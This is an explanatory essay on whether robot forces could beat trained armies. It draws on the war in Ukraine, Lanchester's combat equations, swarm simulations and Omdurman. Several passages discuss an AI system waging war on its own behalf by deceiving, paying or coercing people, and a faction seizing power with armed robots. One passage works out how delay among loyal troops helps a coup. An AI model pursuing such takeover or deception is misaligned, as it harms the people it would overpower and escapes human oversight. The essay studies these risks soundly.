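# Could robots defeat a trained human army, and how large an advantage would they need?

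## What it would mean for robots to beat an army

A robot force is one whose machines do the fighting, with few or no soldiers at the front. The machines may be controlled remotely by people, by software, or by both. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it has become a practical question whether such a force could defeat trained soldiers, and how much better, more numerous or faster to replace its machines would have to be. Both armies in that war now use machines for a growing share of surveillance, killing and transport.

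States ask the question mainly because they are short of soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reported that Ukrainian front-line units often had 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, and some only 30 percent. In some sectors no more than 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a Ukrainian ground-robot unit, told CNN that the goal for 2026 was to replace a third of the infantry with drones and robots (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, *‘Robots don’t bleed’*). By November the defence ministry had signed contracts for more than 20,000 ground robots that year, almost double the total for 2025, according to UNIAN's *Украина укрепляет армию НРК, но зима станет серьёзным испытанием*.

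Planners elsewhere have expected something similar for years. Small Wars Journal's *Our New Model Robot Armies* quotes the Australian general Mick Ryan on the battlegroup, a mixed fighting unit that had about 1,200 soldiers at the time. He thought that by 2030 it might need only 250 to 300 soldiers, alongside several thousand robots. Such plans raise the political worry that leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers may go to war more readily. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) examines this worry and describes the effect as still unclear.

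Among writers on AI risk, Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI systems could overpower humanity if they turned against it, and others fear that a small group could use AI to stage a coup. RethinkX's *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* adds a more speculative route, in which a country's robot workers become its soldiers quickly and at low cost. This scenario concerns future general-purpose robots, whereas the machines fighting in Ukraine are simpler and more specialised, and people steer most of them.

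### Remote control, terminal guidance and autonomy

Under remote control, a person steers the machine and fires its weapon over a radio, satellite or cable link. TechRadar's *Ukraine uses new unspooling ground drones for dangerous frontline wire work* describes a plain case: a six-wheeled vehicle unrolls wire obstacles across open ground while the engineers who steer it stay under cover. (The article at one point calls the vehicle "autonomous", which it is not. Press reports often use the word this loosely.)

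Such a machine depends entirely on its link. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a talk of September 2024, Scharre called a drone without its link "useless". Both armies therefore put great effort into jamming, which drowns out the radio or satellite-navigation signals a machine relies on. A fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the machine is immune to jamming, but it limits how far the machine can go. According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can also sever the cable.

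Terminal guidance software steers a drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has chosen. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv. A pilot flew a drone towards a moving car driven by a colleague, selected the car, and let go of the control stick once his monitor confirmed the lock. The drone then flew to the car by itself. In combat, this model's software takes over for the last 500 metres, so jamming at that point is too late to save the target.

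The technique has improved quickly. The version Scharre saw in Ukraine in 2024 kept a patch of pixels in the middle of the picture, without sophisticated machine learning. The drone in NPR's account uses a neural network trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects, though a person still decides what the drone will hit.

Autonomy means a machine performs a task, such as navigating or choosing a target, without a person directing it at that moment. The best-documented lethal example occurred on July 6, 2026, when Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. The drones had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that one drone's software chose its own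 aim point, most likely the station's propane tanks. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians.

This reconstruction is detailed, but it comes from one party to the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the New York Times investigation that made the case public. It reports that Ukrainian specialists found an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer in the wreckage and recovered from it the terrain images used for navigation and the code that defined which kinds of object to attack. Times reporters photographed such computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed.

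Other claims of this sort are based on officials' statements. A Ukrainian presidential adviser says that Ukraine now detects dozens of self-targeting Russian drones a day near Zaporizhzhia, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says that Ukrainian quadcopters in autonomous mode first killed Russian soldiers in 2024.

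The legal distinction between terminal guidance and autonomous targeting is less clear than it looks. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if, once active, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this a functional definition because it depends on the human's role rather than on how the machine is built. Two drones with the same airframe, camera and computer can therefore be classified differently if they run different software. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the same policy allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack "specific target groups" that an operator selected. One could argue that the operators who aimed at a petrol station had selected such a group, and that the software only picked a member of it.

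States have no common definition that would settle the point (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and they have no treaty. In November 2026, the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed only to continue their work for two more years, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

None of these examples is an AI-led offensive, meaning an attack in which AI systems rather than people choose the objectives or direct the fighting. At Zaporizhzhia, people chose the city, the petrol station and when to launch, and software selected a tank as the final target. Even a force made up entirely of weapons that pick their own final targets can be carrying out a human plan.

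### The machines

First-person-view (FPV) drones kill more people at the front than any other weapon. They are small, cheap attack drones that pilots fly using live video from the drone's camera. Together with scouting drones, they have created the kill zone, a strip on both sides of the front line where drones hit most of what moves. RAND describes a battlefield where the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the line.

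A ground robot is an uncrewed vehicle on wheels, tracks or legs, which soldiers call an unmanned ground vehicle or UGV. It carries far more than a small drone, but it is slower and easier to see. DELTA, the Ukrainian army's combat-management software, recorded 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026).

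Fighting is a small part of what Ukraine's ground robots do. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that combat accounts for 2 percent of the robots' tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a whole battalion of them. DELTA has 9,072 ground robot missions for March 2026 and lists them as supply and evacuation. Deccan Herald put the army's total for that month at more than 9,000, but described them as missions by ground robots with explosives, machine guns or other weapons. The two figures are probably the same count, mislabeled in one of the sources.

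Uncrewed aircraft range from quadcopters that one soldier can carry to jets. In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered production of two uncrewed jets, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, to fly beside crewed fighters. It wants more than 150 by the end of the decade at about $30 million each, roughly a third of the price of an F-35 fighter, Hindustan Times reports. In an October test, the pilot of a crewed F-22 gave a YFQ-44A general tactical instructions in flight, and the YFQ-44A's software determined how to carry them out.

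Uncrewed boats are the last item on the list. In July 2026 one crossed to Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land on the Black Sea, and landed a ground robot armed with a machine gun, which then opened fire. Two years earlier, Ukraine had sent commandos to raid the same place. According to Bidochko, the brigade responsible thinks this was the first time a robot had delivered another robot into combat.

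The humanoid soldiers that people tend to picture when they hear the word "robot" are still being tested. *March of the Machines* (Campbell, 2026) describes one, the Phantom MK-1, which an American company is trying out in Ukraine. Vision of Humanity, a site of the Institute for Economics & Peace, cites a Stanford finding that AI-powered robots still fail nine in ten everyday tasks. That figure matters mostly for the idea of turning robot workers into troops, since a tracked vehicle with a machine gun does not need everyday skills.

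### Four levels of winning

Beating an army can mean at least four things: winning an engagement, a battle or a campaign, or gaining lasting control of a country. An engagement is a single fight, over a trench or a building, and may last minutes. A battle is a series of engagements over an important place, such as a town. A campaign is a series of battles that achieves a war aim, such as taking a province or making the other army stop fighting. Lasting control of a country means that its people, police and officials keep obeying the winner.

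Robots that win an engagement may still be unable to hold the ground. Zinkevych's unit won one in summer 2025, when two Russian soldiers in a trench in Ukraine's Kharkiv region surrendered to ground robots and drones that the unit steered from miles away, with no infantry present. But soldiers must follow to hold such ground, or at least to change the robots' batteries, according to Deccan Herald. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, expects ground robots to struggle to hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry.

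A force can win many engagements without winning the campaign, because after each loss the enemy can bring up reserves, shell the position it lost and change its methods. By April 2026, analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, an American group that tracks the war in Ukraine, credited Ukraine's lead in drones with helping to stall Russian advances. But they judged that neither side had achieved a decisive advantage, as Kottasová and colleagues report.

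Even after breaking the enemy's brigades, a force that wants lasting control must police towns, deal with officials who may refuse orders, and contend with former soldiers who went home with their rifles. A weapon that is very good at destroying vehicles helps little with these tasks.

### What a trained army consists of

Riflemen are only one part of an army. Artillery hits targets many kilometres away, and scouting drones now find those targets. Air defence shoots down aircraft and drones. Engineers lay mines and wire, and clear the enemy's. Supply troops bring up ammunition, water and batteries. Bidochko describes supplies moving from large trucks to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally to soldiers on foot. Commanders and their staffs decide where all of this goes, and can shift guns or reserves to a threatened sector.

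An army now has robots of its own. Fakti.bg's *BI*, a digest of a Business Insider report from November 2026, says that Oleksandr Yabchanka, who heads robotic systems in a Ukrainian battalion, counts Russian drones among the main problems for his ground vehicles. Ukrainian units have started mounting machine guns and net launchers on the robots to counter the drones, though most of these systems are still being tested or in limited use. The defenders also use cheaper measures in Zaporizhzhia, where Tom's Hardware reports that they have hung some 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

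A robot force therefore faces soldiers who have robots of their own. A lead that would be decisive against an army without drones may bring only a stalemate against one that has them.

The same fact limits what the war in Ukraine can show. Ukraine's robots have a trained army behind them, with pilots, mechanics, planners and artillery, and RAND notes that remote control does not drastically reduce the number of people a force needs. Volodymyr Dehtyarov, an officer of Ukraine's Khartia Corps, told Deccan Herald that success with ground robots "always comes down to how well the commander, staff and operators are trained". The war is therefore direct evidence of what remotely controlled machines can do for a good army, but at best indirect evidence of what a force could do if AI systems led it or if it had no army behind it.

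### Who might use a robot force, and what it must do

How hard it is to win depends on who is fighting and what they want to achieve. A state at war has factories, allies and soldiers who can follow behind the robots, and it may only want to win a battle or campaign.

A small group trying to seize power, such as a faction that controls a stock of armed robots, has fewer resources and a harder aim, since it needs lasting control. But it may never have to fight the whole army if most units hesitate or arrive too late. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could reach non-state armed groups and criminal organisations, according to Anews, but a group with such weapons would still be far from controlling a country.

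An AI system acting on its own behalf would have to obtain machines, keep them running and direct them, either without people or with people it had deceived, paid or coerced. Of the three cases, only this one requires an AI-led offensive, though a state or a faction could choose to launch one.

In each case the winner has to perform the same tasks:

- Put soldiers out of action faster than the soldiers, their guns and their drones destroy robots, and keep that up for as long as the enemy goes on fighting.
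- Keep the machines under control, or able to act usefully without it, while the enemy jams signals, cuts cables and hunts for the operators.
- Take ground and stay on it, including trenches, cellars and city blocks where people can hide.
- Power, supply and repair the machines, and replace losses at least as fast as they occur.

Success at one task, such as winning firefights, does not make up for failure at another, such as holding ground. According to Deccan Herald, most of Ukraine's ground robots last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy finds and destroys them. Without fresh batteries or replacements, a force of such machines could win every firefight one day and lose its trench to a patrol the next.

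## Calculating the advantage a robot force needs

Most attempts to calculate how much better one force must be than another start from equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. They describe a fight using only the size of each side and the rate at which it puts the other out of action. The equations are crude, but they show how far quality can make up for numbers, a trade-off that anyone who wants to replace soldiers with robots faces.

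R is the number of working robots, and H is the number of soldiers still fighting. One robot puts r soldiers out of action per day, and one soldier puts h robots out of action per day. The effectiveness ratio is r divided by h. A ratio of 5 means a robot disables soldiers five times as fast as a soldier disables robots. Better aim raises the ratio by increasing r, while armour and speed raise it by making robots harder to disable, which lowers h.

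### The square law

Suppose every robot can find and hit a soldier, every soldier can find and hit a robot, and whoever destroys a target moves on to the next one at once. The army's daily losses then depend on how many robots are shooting, and the robots' losses on how many soldiers are shooting:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -rR, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -hH$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves dH/dR = rR/hH. Multiplying out gives hH dH = rR dR, and integrating both sides gives

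$$rR^2 - hH^2 = \text{constant}$$

Because this quantity never changes sign, only one side can ever reach zero, as MacKay (2005) explains in *Lanchester combat models*. If rR² is larger than hH² at the start, the robots win. In terms of the starting numbers, they need

$$\frac{r}{h} > \left(\frac{H_0}{R_0}\right)^2$$

The robot force's strength grows with the square of its numbers because each extra robot adds its own fire and gives the soldiers one more target, so every other robot lasts a little longer.

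Under the square law, an outnumbered force needs a disproportionately large advantage in effectiveness. If 100,000 robots fight 1,000,000 soldiers, each robot must be 100 times as effective as a soldier to make the sides even. A robot ten times as effective as a soldier has only a tenth of the effectiveness needed, because the law squares the ten-to-one ratio in numbers. Robots that outnumber the soldiers three to one can win if each is just over one ninth as effective as a soldier.

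Results also change quickly around the threshold. In the first example, the two forces destroy each other at a ratio of exactly 100, but about 30,000 robots survive at 110 and about 71,000 at 200.

These calculations assume that both sides fight with all their units at the same time. MacKay gives an example in which red has twice as many units as green, but green's units are three times as effective. Red wins if all the units fight at once, but if green can split red into two equal halves and fight them one after the other, green wins with nearly 60 percent of its force left. In general, splitting an enemy into N equal parts and fighting them one at a time divides its fighting strength by N.

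If 100,000 robots could meet the million soldiers in ten separate groups of 100,000, they would need a ratio of only 10. If the robots instead arrived in ten waves of 10,000 and the whole army met each wave, they would need a ratio of 1,000. How a commander uses the force can therefore matter as much as the quality of the machines.

### What to count

Deciding what to count in R and H can be difficult. An army with its own drones, for example, is a mixed force, and MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed force is the average effectiveness of its units times the square of their total number. Adding unarmed machines can therefore make a force stronger. If 10,000 armed robots advance with 10,000 unarmed ones that look the same, average effectiveness halves but the number of targets doubles, so the force becomes twice as strong. This works only while the opposing soldiers cannot tell which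 robots are armed.

Planners sometimes count a tank as, say, 30 soldiers before applying the square law. MacKay considers this a mistake because it squares the tank's quality along with the number of tanks. A robot's firepower belongs in r, and R should be the number of machines.

H should include only the soldiers who can shoot at robots. If 300,000 of the million soldiers are in the fight and the rest drive trucks, repair guns or wait in reserve, 100,000 robots need a ratio of 9 instead of 100. But support units make the fighters more effective. In MacKay's simplest version, where a fighter's effectiveness rises in proportion to the support behind it, a force is strongest with half its units in support. Robots also need pilots and mechanics, whom a count of armed machines leaves out.

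The equations fit one-way attack drones poorly. An FPV drone destroys itself when it attacks, whether or not anyone shoots at it, so much of its loss rate doesn't depend on the number of enemy soldiers. For these weapons, it is more useful to estimate how many drones it takes to put one soldier out of action and how many the attacker can get.

### The linear law

Lanchester had a different law for fights in which a larger force cannot concentrate its fire. His example was ancient hand-to-hand combat, in which each man fights one opponent and the others wait their turn. The modern equivalent is unaimed fire, such as artillery shelling a wood where the gunners know that troops are hiding but cannot see them. The more soldiers there are in the wood, the more of them each shell hits:

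$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -rRH, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -hHR$$

Here r and h are rates per target present, so they are not directly comparable with the rates in the square law. Dividing one equation by the other cancels both R and H on the right-hand side and leaves dH/dR = r/h. Soldiers and robots therefore disappear in a fixed proportion, and the robots win if

$$\frac{r}{h} > \frac{H_0}{R_0}$$

Under the linear law, the 100,000 robots need a ratio of 10 against a million soldiers, and robots with a three-to-one lead in numbers need one third. The linear law therefore requires a lower ratio than the square law for a small force of excellent robots, and a higher one for a large force of poor robots.

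Under either law, if 100,000 robots only just destroy a million soldiers, ten soldiers are lost for every robot. The laws differ in how effective each robot must be to achieve this. It must be 100 times as effective as a soldier if ten soldiers can all shoot at it at once, but only ten times as effective if they have to fight it one at a time.

Under the linear law, MacKay notes, the strength of unaimed fire is inversely proportional to the area over which the enemy has spread out. If the soldiers spread over twice the area and the robots do not, the robots need twice the ratio. For a tank battle, MacKay advises hiding and dispersing so that the enemy has to fire blind, while still aiming one's own shots.

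Robot combat in Ukraine has features of both laws. Drone pilots aim at individual soldiers, which suggests the square law, but the soldiers cannot concentrate their fire as that law requires. Where a handful of them hold a long stretch of front, a soldier in a cellar 3 kilometres away cannot help shoot down a robot.

MacKay models a similar case, in which a few very effective units face a crowd. The few find targets easily, while most of the crowd cannot get a shot at them. In the model, robots are destroyed as though only one soldier were fighting each of them. With 100,000 robots, a million soldiers and a ratio of 10, the army has lost 39 percent of its soldiers when half the robots are gone. Under the square law, it would have lost about 4 percent. MacKay warns that the model holds only for the early stages. As targets become scarcer, the fight turns back into an ordinary square-law battle,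 which the smaller force may still lose.

### Breaking points

Armies normally stop fighting before they lose every soldier. The share of losses at which a force stops is called its breaking point. An opponent that keeps fighting needs a smaller advantage to defeat a force that has a breaking point.

Suppose the soldiers quit after losing 30 percent and the robots never quit. The robots then only have to cut the army to 0.7 of its starting size before the last robot fails. Putting those end points into the square law gives

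$$\frac{r}{h} > \left(\frac{H_0}{R_0}\right)^2 (1 - 0.7^2) = 0.51\left(\frac{H_0}{R_0}\right)^2$$

If the army gives up after losing 30 percent of its soldiers, the advantage that 100,000 robots need against a million soldiers falls from 100 to 51. The drop is smaller than 70 percent because the army is at its largest and most dangerous while it takes its first losses. Under the linear law, where numbers give no such extra protection, the requirement falls by the full 70 percent, from 10 to 3. If the robots' owner also gives up after losing 30 percent of them, the requirements return to 100 and 10.

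The table gives the effectiveness ratio that the robots must exceed in each case.

| Starting forces | The fight ends when | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 robot per 10 soldiers | one side is gone | 100 | 10 |
| 1 robot per 10 soldiers | soldiers lose 30%, or all robots are gone | 51 | 3 |
| Equal numbers | one side is gone | 1 | 1 |
| Equal numbers | soldiers lose 30%, or all robots are gone | 0.51 | 0.30 |
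| 3 robots per soldier | one side is gone | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 3 robots per soldier | soldiers lose 30%, or all robots are gone | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The 30 percent threshold is an assumption, and there are good reasons to doubt that soldiers break at any fixed level of losses. The undermanned Ukrainian units that Livingstone described were still holding their positions, often at little more than half strength. Not all the missing soldiers were casualties, since some posts had probably never been filled, and the gaps opened over years rather than in one battle. Still, if units collapsed whenever 30 percent of their soldiers were gone, many of these would have collapsed long ago.

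Soldiers can also stop fighting much earlier. Two Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robots in the Kharkiv region in 2025, for example. Soldiers could plausibly give up because they are cut off, out of ammunition or unable to hurt the attacker, and a count of losses doesn't include any of these. The equations also can't represent a collapse that spreads from one unit to the next.

The assumption that robots never quit may also be wrong. Machines feel no fear, but their owners may want to keep some for the next battle. An AI system in command might fight to the last robot if it valued only the objective, or withdraw early if it needed the machines for its own survival. The equations don't show which is more likely.

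### Many cheap aircraft against a few good ones

The same arithmetic underlies a recent argument about how AI will affect air forces. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), examines quantity against quality as one of the four competitions. The others concern hiding, command and cyber warfare. Burdette et al. call their assessment preliminary and recommend that the US military look for ways to use AI to gain mass.

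ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* compares the Messerschmitt Me 262, a German jet fighter of the Second World War, with the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. The analysts put the jet's advantage in lethality at about 9 to 1. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs are enough to cancel that advantage, since three squared is nine. The analysts also suggest that 9 to 1 is probably about as large a lead in quality as one side can get over a sophisticated opponent.

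In the modern version, 300 excellent autonomous fighters with the same 9 to 1 advantage meet 950 cheaper ones. The fighting strength of the 300 is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and that of the 950 is 950², or 902,500. The cheaper aircraft win with about 304 left, which is the square root of the difference. With 900 cheaper aircraft, the two sides would have wiped each other out. ScienceBlog writes that the cheaper swarm wins "every time", which is true of the equation but not of real air battles, where chance and tactics matter.

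On this argument, AI matters because it lowers the price of aircraft. An uncrewed fighter needs no ejection seat, life support or cockpit, and no pilot who needs continual training. Its owner can store it for years, much like a missile. By the report's estimate, a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. At that ratio, 950 robotic fighters cost as much as about 202 J-20s. The side with more aircraft therefore wins and spends a third less.

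The result depends heavily on the square law. Under that law, a side needs three times as many aircraft to offset a 9 to 1 disadvantage, so cheap aircraft save money if each costs less than a third as much as an expensive one. The American YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A cost roughly a third as much as an F-35, so the total cost would be about the same. Under the linear law, a side would need 2,700 cheap aircraft to match the 300 expensive ones, and at a price ratio of 4.7 to 1 they would cost almost twice as much in total.

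Losses in the Battle of Britain, the Pacific air war and the Korean War do not follow the square law, and massing aircraft in those campaigns did not bring the advantage the law predicts, even though Lanchester had expected his aimed-fire model to apply to air combat. The RAND example also combines a lethality ratio from 1945 with a price ratio from today, and the 4.7 is not an estimate of how many Valkyries a J-20 would shoot down.

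If the 9 to 1 ceiling on quality also applied to ground combat, which is a large assumption, a robot force could beat a modern army three times its size under the square law and nine times its size under the linear law. The 100,000 robots would lose to the million soldiers under either law, unless the soldiers stopped fighting early.

### The 3:1 rule

Soldiers use a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* traces it to Lanchester's conclusion that commanders should mass their forces. But the number three does not follow from his equations. In them, an attacker who outnumbers the defender three to one can beat a defender who is up to nine times as effective under the square law, or up to three times as effective under the linear law. The rule is correct only if cover, prepared positions and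 knowledge of the ground make defenders about that much more effective.

In *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, Liang and Zhong (2025) report critics' objections that it is unclear which units to count, that there is little evidence for the rule, and that its derivation lacks rigour. To examine how chance affects the rule, they model the two armies as a pair of jostling particles. The square law gives the battle's most likely path, and random shocks push it off that path. In their model, an attacker with 60 units faces a defender with 20, and each side gives up when its losses reach a chosen level.

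When an attacker outnumbers a defender three to one and both sides tolerate the same losses, they break even if the defender is nine times as effective, as the square law predicts. If the attacker gives up after losing 30 percent of its force and the defender after losing 50 percent, the square law puts the break-even point at 6.12 times, and with chance included the defender keeps the advantage even somewhat below that. An attacker that tolerates fewer losses than the defender can therefore lose despite its greater numbers. A robot force would presumably tolerate more losses than its human opponent if its owner cared little about the machines.

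The paper's probabilities are less trustworthy than this general point. In many of the runs, the attacker's chance of winning drifts towards 50 percent as the battle goes on, whichever side is more effective. This may be because the model makes the variance of a side's losses grow with the product of the two armies' sizes. If hits were independent events at the rate given by the square law, the variance would grow only with the size of the enemy force, and a fight between large armies would be much more predictable.

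Having more units does not average out chance events that affect all of them at once, such as bad weather or a wrong order from the top. A robot force could be especially exposed to such events. If all its machines run the same software or use the same radio band, a single flaw or a new jammer can affect the whole force on the same day.

### Checking the laws against battles

Fitting the laws to past battles has given disappointing results. Analysts have tried with battles including Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and the 1943 tank battle at Kursk, and MacKay concludes that the fit turns out "not to be so good". This does not surprise him, because the square law describes constant, tactically blind slaughter, in which nobody is likely to keep accurate daily records. Good records usually cover a series of smaller fights instead.

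A more flexible approach is to estimate the exponent from data. The operations researcher Jerome Bracken proposed a general formula in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers and the enemy's, each raised to some power. The robots then need a ratio above (H₀/R₀) to the power α, where α is 2 under the square law and 1 under the linear law. The best-fitting values vary widely between battles, so MacKay judged such a model to be of little use for predicting any particular one.

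Dean Hartley's analysis of a range of battles implies an α of about 0.7. Taken literally, 100,000 robots would need a ratio of only 5 against a million soldiers. However, doubling the number of robots would raise their fighting strength by only about 60 percent, which would make it harder to win by adding large numbers of cheap robots. In this fit, a side's losses rise more with its own numbers than with the enemy's, possibly because a bigger force offers more targets but can't bring all its weapons to bear.

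### Checking the laws in simulations

Simulations let researchers repeat the same fight with different numbers. In *A Metamodel for Describing the Outcomes of the MANA Cellular Automaton Combat Model*, Lauren (2005) used a program from New Zealand's Defence Technology Agency in which simulated fighters move across a grid according to simple preferences. In each time step, a fighter within range of an enemy had a 1 percent chance of dying. Both sides had the same firing range, and fighters picked their targets at random.

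Lauren examined in detail a scenario in which two sides met and fought at several force ratios. Under the square law, a side with twice the numbers and equal weapons should at first lose one fighter for every two it kills. In the simulation, the loss-exchange ratio (one side's losses divided by the other's) stayed around 1 whatever the force ratio, and any change was against the larger side.

The linear law predicts a constant one-for-one exchange of losses between equally effective fighters. The larger side still wins because it has more fighters to lose, but its numbers do not protect its members. Lauren gives a geometric explanation, in which the front line bends and breaks up as the fighters react to one another, and the way each side spreads out changes with its numbers. He measured this spread by dividing the battlefield into smaller and smaller squares and counting how many contained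 fighters. His equation, which accounts for this pattern, matched the results well, though he presents it as promising rather than proven. It did at least as well as Lanchester's equations in most of the other scenarios he tried.

In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated a fight closer to robot warfare, in which one drone swarm attacks a valuable target and another defends it. Each drone shoots at the nearest enemy, and its chance of a kill falls smoothly with distance. The attackers swerve around the defenders, while the defenders fly straight at the middle of the attacking swarm.

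They then found that the number of defenders needed to stop the attack is proportional to the number of attackers and to the attackers' relative rate of fire raised to the power 0.6. The square law implies a power of 0.5 and the linear law a power of 1, so these swarms almost follow the square law. If the 0.6 power held well beyond the range of the simulations, a swarm with one tenth of its enemy's numbers would need about 46 times the rate of fire, other things being equal.

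Weapon range also matters, but its effect is much less gradual. When the defenders' range fell below a critical value, the attacking swarm was in effect 10 to 100 times as large, and adding defenders was nearly futile. The authors think the critical value is linked to the distance at which the attackers start to swerve. Their formula for a single shot has no such sudden change, so a designer who looked only at the weapon would not have expected one. This is a serious problem for using a single number as the effectiveness ratio, because a robot that shoots twice as fast may still achieve almost nothing if the enemy can stay just out of range.

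Clark and colleagues illustrate the trade-off above the cliff with a planner facing 50 attackers that have a range of 6. The planner can buy defending drones that fire twice as fast as the attackers but have a range of only 4, or drones that fire at the same speed as the attackers and have a range of 6. According to their fitted formula, the planner would need about 99 of the faster-firing drones or about 83 of the longer-range ones.

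Movement also mattered. In a sample run with 40 identical drones on each side, the only difference was that the attackers swerved and the defenders did not. The attackers destroyed all the defenders and then the target, whereas Lanchester's laws would have predicted a draw.

The paper stresses that these are properties of its model, and that the model must be tested against hardware separately. The simulated swarms also fight in the open, and neither side has soldiers who can dig in or hide in buildings. The simulation is therefore better evidence about drones fighting drones than about drones fighting infantry.

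### What the formulas can settle

If robots are outnumbered ten to one, the formulas in this section require each robot to be about 5 to 100 times as effective as a soldier, assuming no soldiers quit. That range is too wide for a prediction, but it can rule out some plans. For example, under all of these formulas, 100,000 robots that are each twice as effective as a soldier would fail to defeat a million soldiers in a straight fight. To win, the robots would need the soldiers to give up early, or a way to fight them a few at a time.

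The formulas cannot supply the ratio. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, has written about how little is known empirically about real combat, which modellers call the "base of sand" problem. A more detailed computer model does not solve this problem if its inputs are guesses.

An analyst also cannot infer the ratio directly from the losses in a war. Suppose robots outnumber soldiers three to one and each robot is exactly as effective as a soldier. Under the square law, the robots will destroy the soldiers while losing about one robot for every six soldiers. An observer who took that loss-exchange ratio as a measure of the robots' quality would wrongly conclude that each robot was six times as good as a soldier, and would overestimate how well the same robots would do against a larger army.

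The ratio can also change during the fight. If jamming stops the robots from shooting for half of each day while they remain exposed to fire, r falls by half, and they must be twice as effective the rest of the time to compensate. Replacements also change R and H, so the outcome of a long war depends partly on how fast one side can build robots and the other can recruit soldiers.

Winning may mean something the equations do not measure. The historical research organisation HERO compiled data on land engagements of the Second World War, including 11 at Anzio and 20 on the road to Rome. It judged who had won by considering casualties, how far each side had advanced, and a subjective estimate of how much of his objective the commander had achieved (The Dupuy Institute, 2018). A robot force could have a favourable loss ratio and still fail by that standard.

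The number of soldiers who arrive in time may matter most when a small group tries to seize power. If the group has 2,000 armed robots and 1,000 soldiers respond in the first hours, the square law implies that each robot needs to be only a quarter as effective as a soldier. If 10,000 soldiers respond together, each robot needs to be 25 times as effective. Delay and confusion among loyal units can therefore reduce the effectiveness the robots need by a factor of a hundred, so the outcome of a coup depends less on the technology than that of a conventional war does.

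The same equations apply to an AI system fighting on its own behalf, since they do not depend on who gives the orders. But the quality of command affects r and h, because it determines whether a machine is in the right place with a working weapon and a target. Any ratio estimated from Ukraine today reflects the skill of human pilots and staff. An AI-led force might do better or worse, and neither Lanchester's laws nor the swarm simulations provide a figure for the difference.

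## What large advantages achieved in past wars

Some armies have won with very small losses, as in two well-recorded cases, the battle of Omdurman in 1898 and the Gulf War of 1991. In both, the winners had much better weapons, but the losers also fought in ways that made those weapons most effective.

### Omdurman

In September 1898 Herbert Kitchener led about 25,800 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops against Omdurman, the capital of the Mahdist state in Sudan. In his despatch, Kitchener first estimated the enemy at 35,000 men, then revised this to 40,000 to 50,000. His army had artillery, gunboats on the Nile and 20 Maxims, an early machine gun. Under the square law, an effectiveness ratio of about 4 would have offset even the highest estimate of Mahdist numbers.

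Kitchener's infantry waited behind thorn barricades and trenches, with a clear field of fire in every direction. The Mahdists attacked across open ground soon after dawn. The guns opened fire at 2,800 yards, and the main attack had failed by shortly after 8 a.m. According to Hansard, the record of the British parliament, officers counted 10,600 bodies on the field and estimated that another 16,000 men were wounded. Kitchener's army had about 48 dead and 382 wounded, so about 220 Mahdists died for each of his soldiers killed.

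In a letter printed in The London Gazette's *Nile Expedition, 1898*, Kitchener's superior, General Francis Grenfell, attributed the low losses to accurate fire that destroyed the enemy at long range, before most of Kitchener's force came under severe rifle fire. The 21st Lancers, a cavalry regiment, gave up that advantage when they charged what they took to be a few hundred men and ran into about 2,500 more hidden in a dip in the ground. The first four wounded officers on The London Gazette's casualty list were all serving with the Lancers and had sword or spear wounds.

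The night before the battle, Kitchener heard that the Mahdist ruler, the Khalifa Abdallahi, was considering a night attack. He sent villagers towards the enemy camp to spread word that the British were planning one too, and the Khalifa stayed where he was until morning. In the dark, the spearmen could have come much closer before the British saw them and began shooting. Fifteen years earlier, the Mahdists had destroyed an Egyptian army under a British general, William Hicks, although it too had rifles and artillery.

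Kitchener took Omdurman the same day, but the Khalifa escaped and fought on for another year. Anglo-Egyptian troops killed him in November 1899, which was "the signal for wholesale surrender", according to a despatch in The London Gazette. Britain and Egypt then ruled Sudan until 1956. About two thirds of Kitchener's soldiers had been Egyptian or Sudanese, so the victors did not have to garrison the country with British troops alone.

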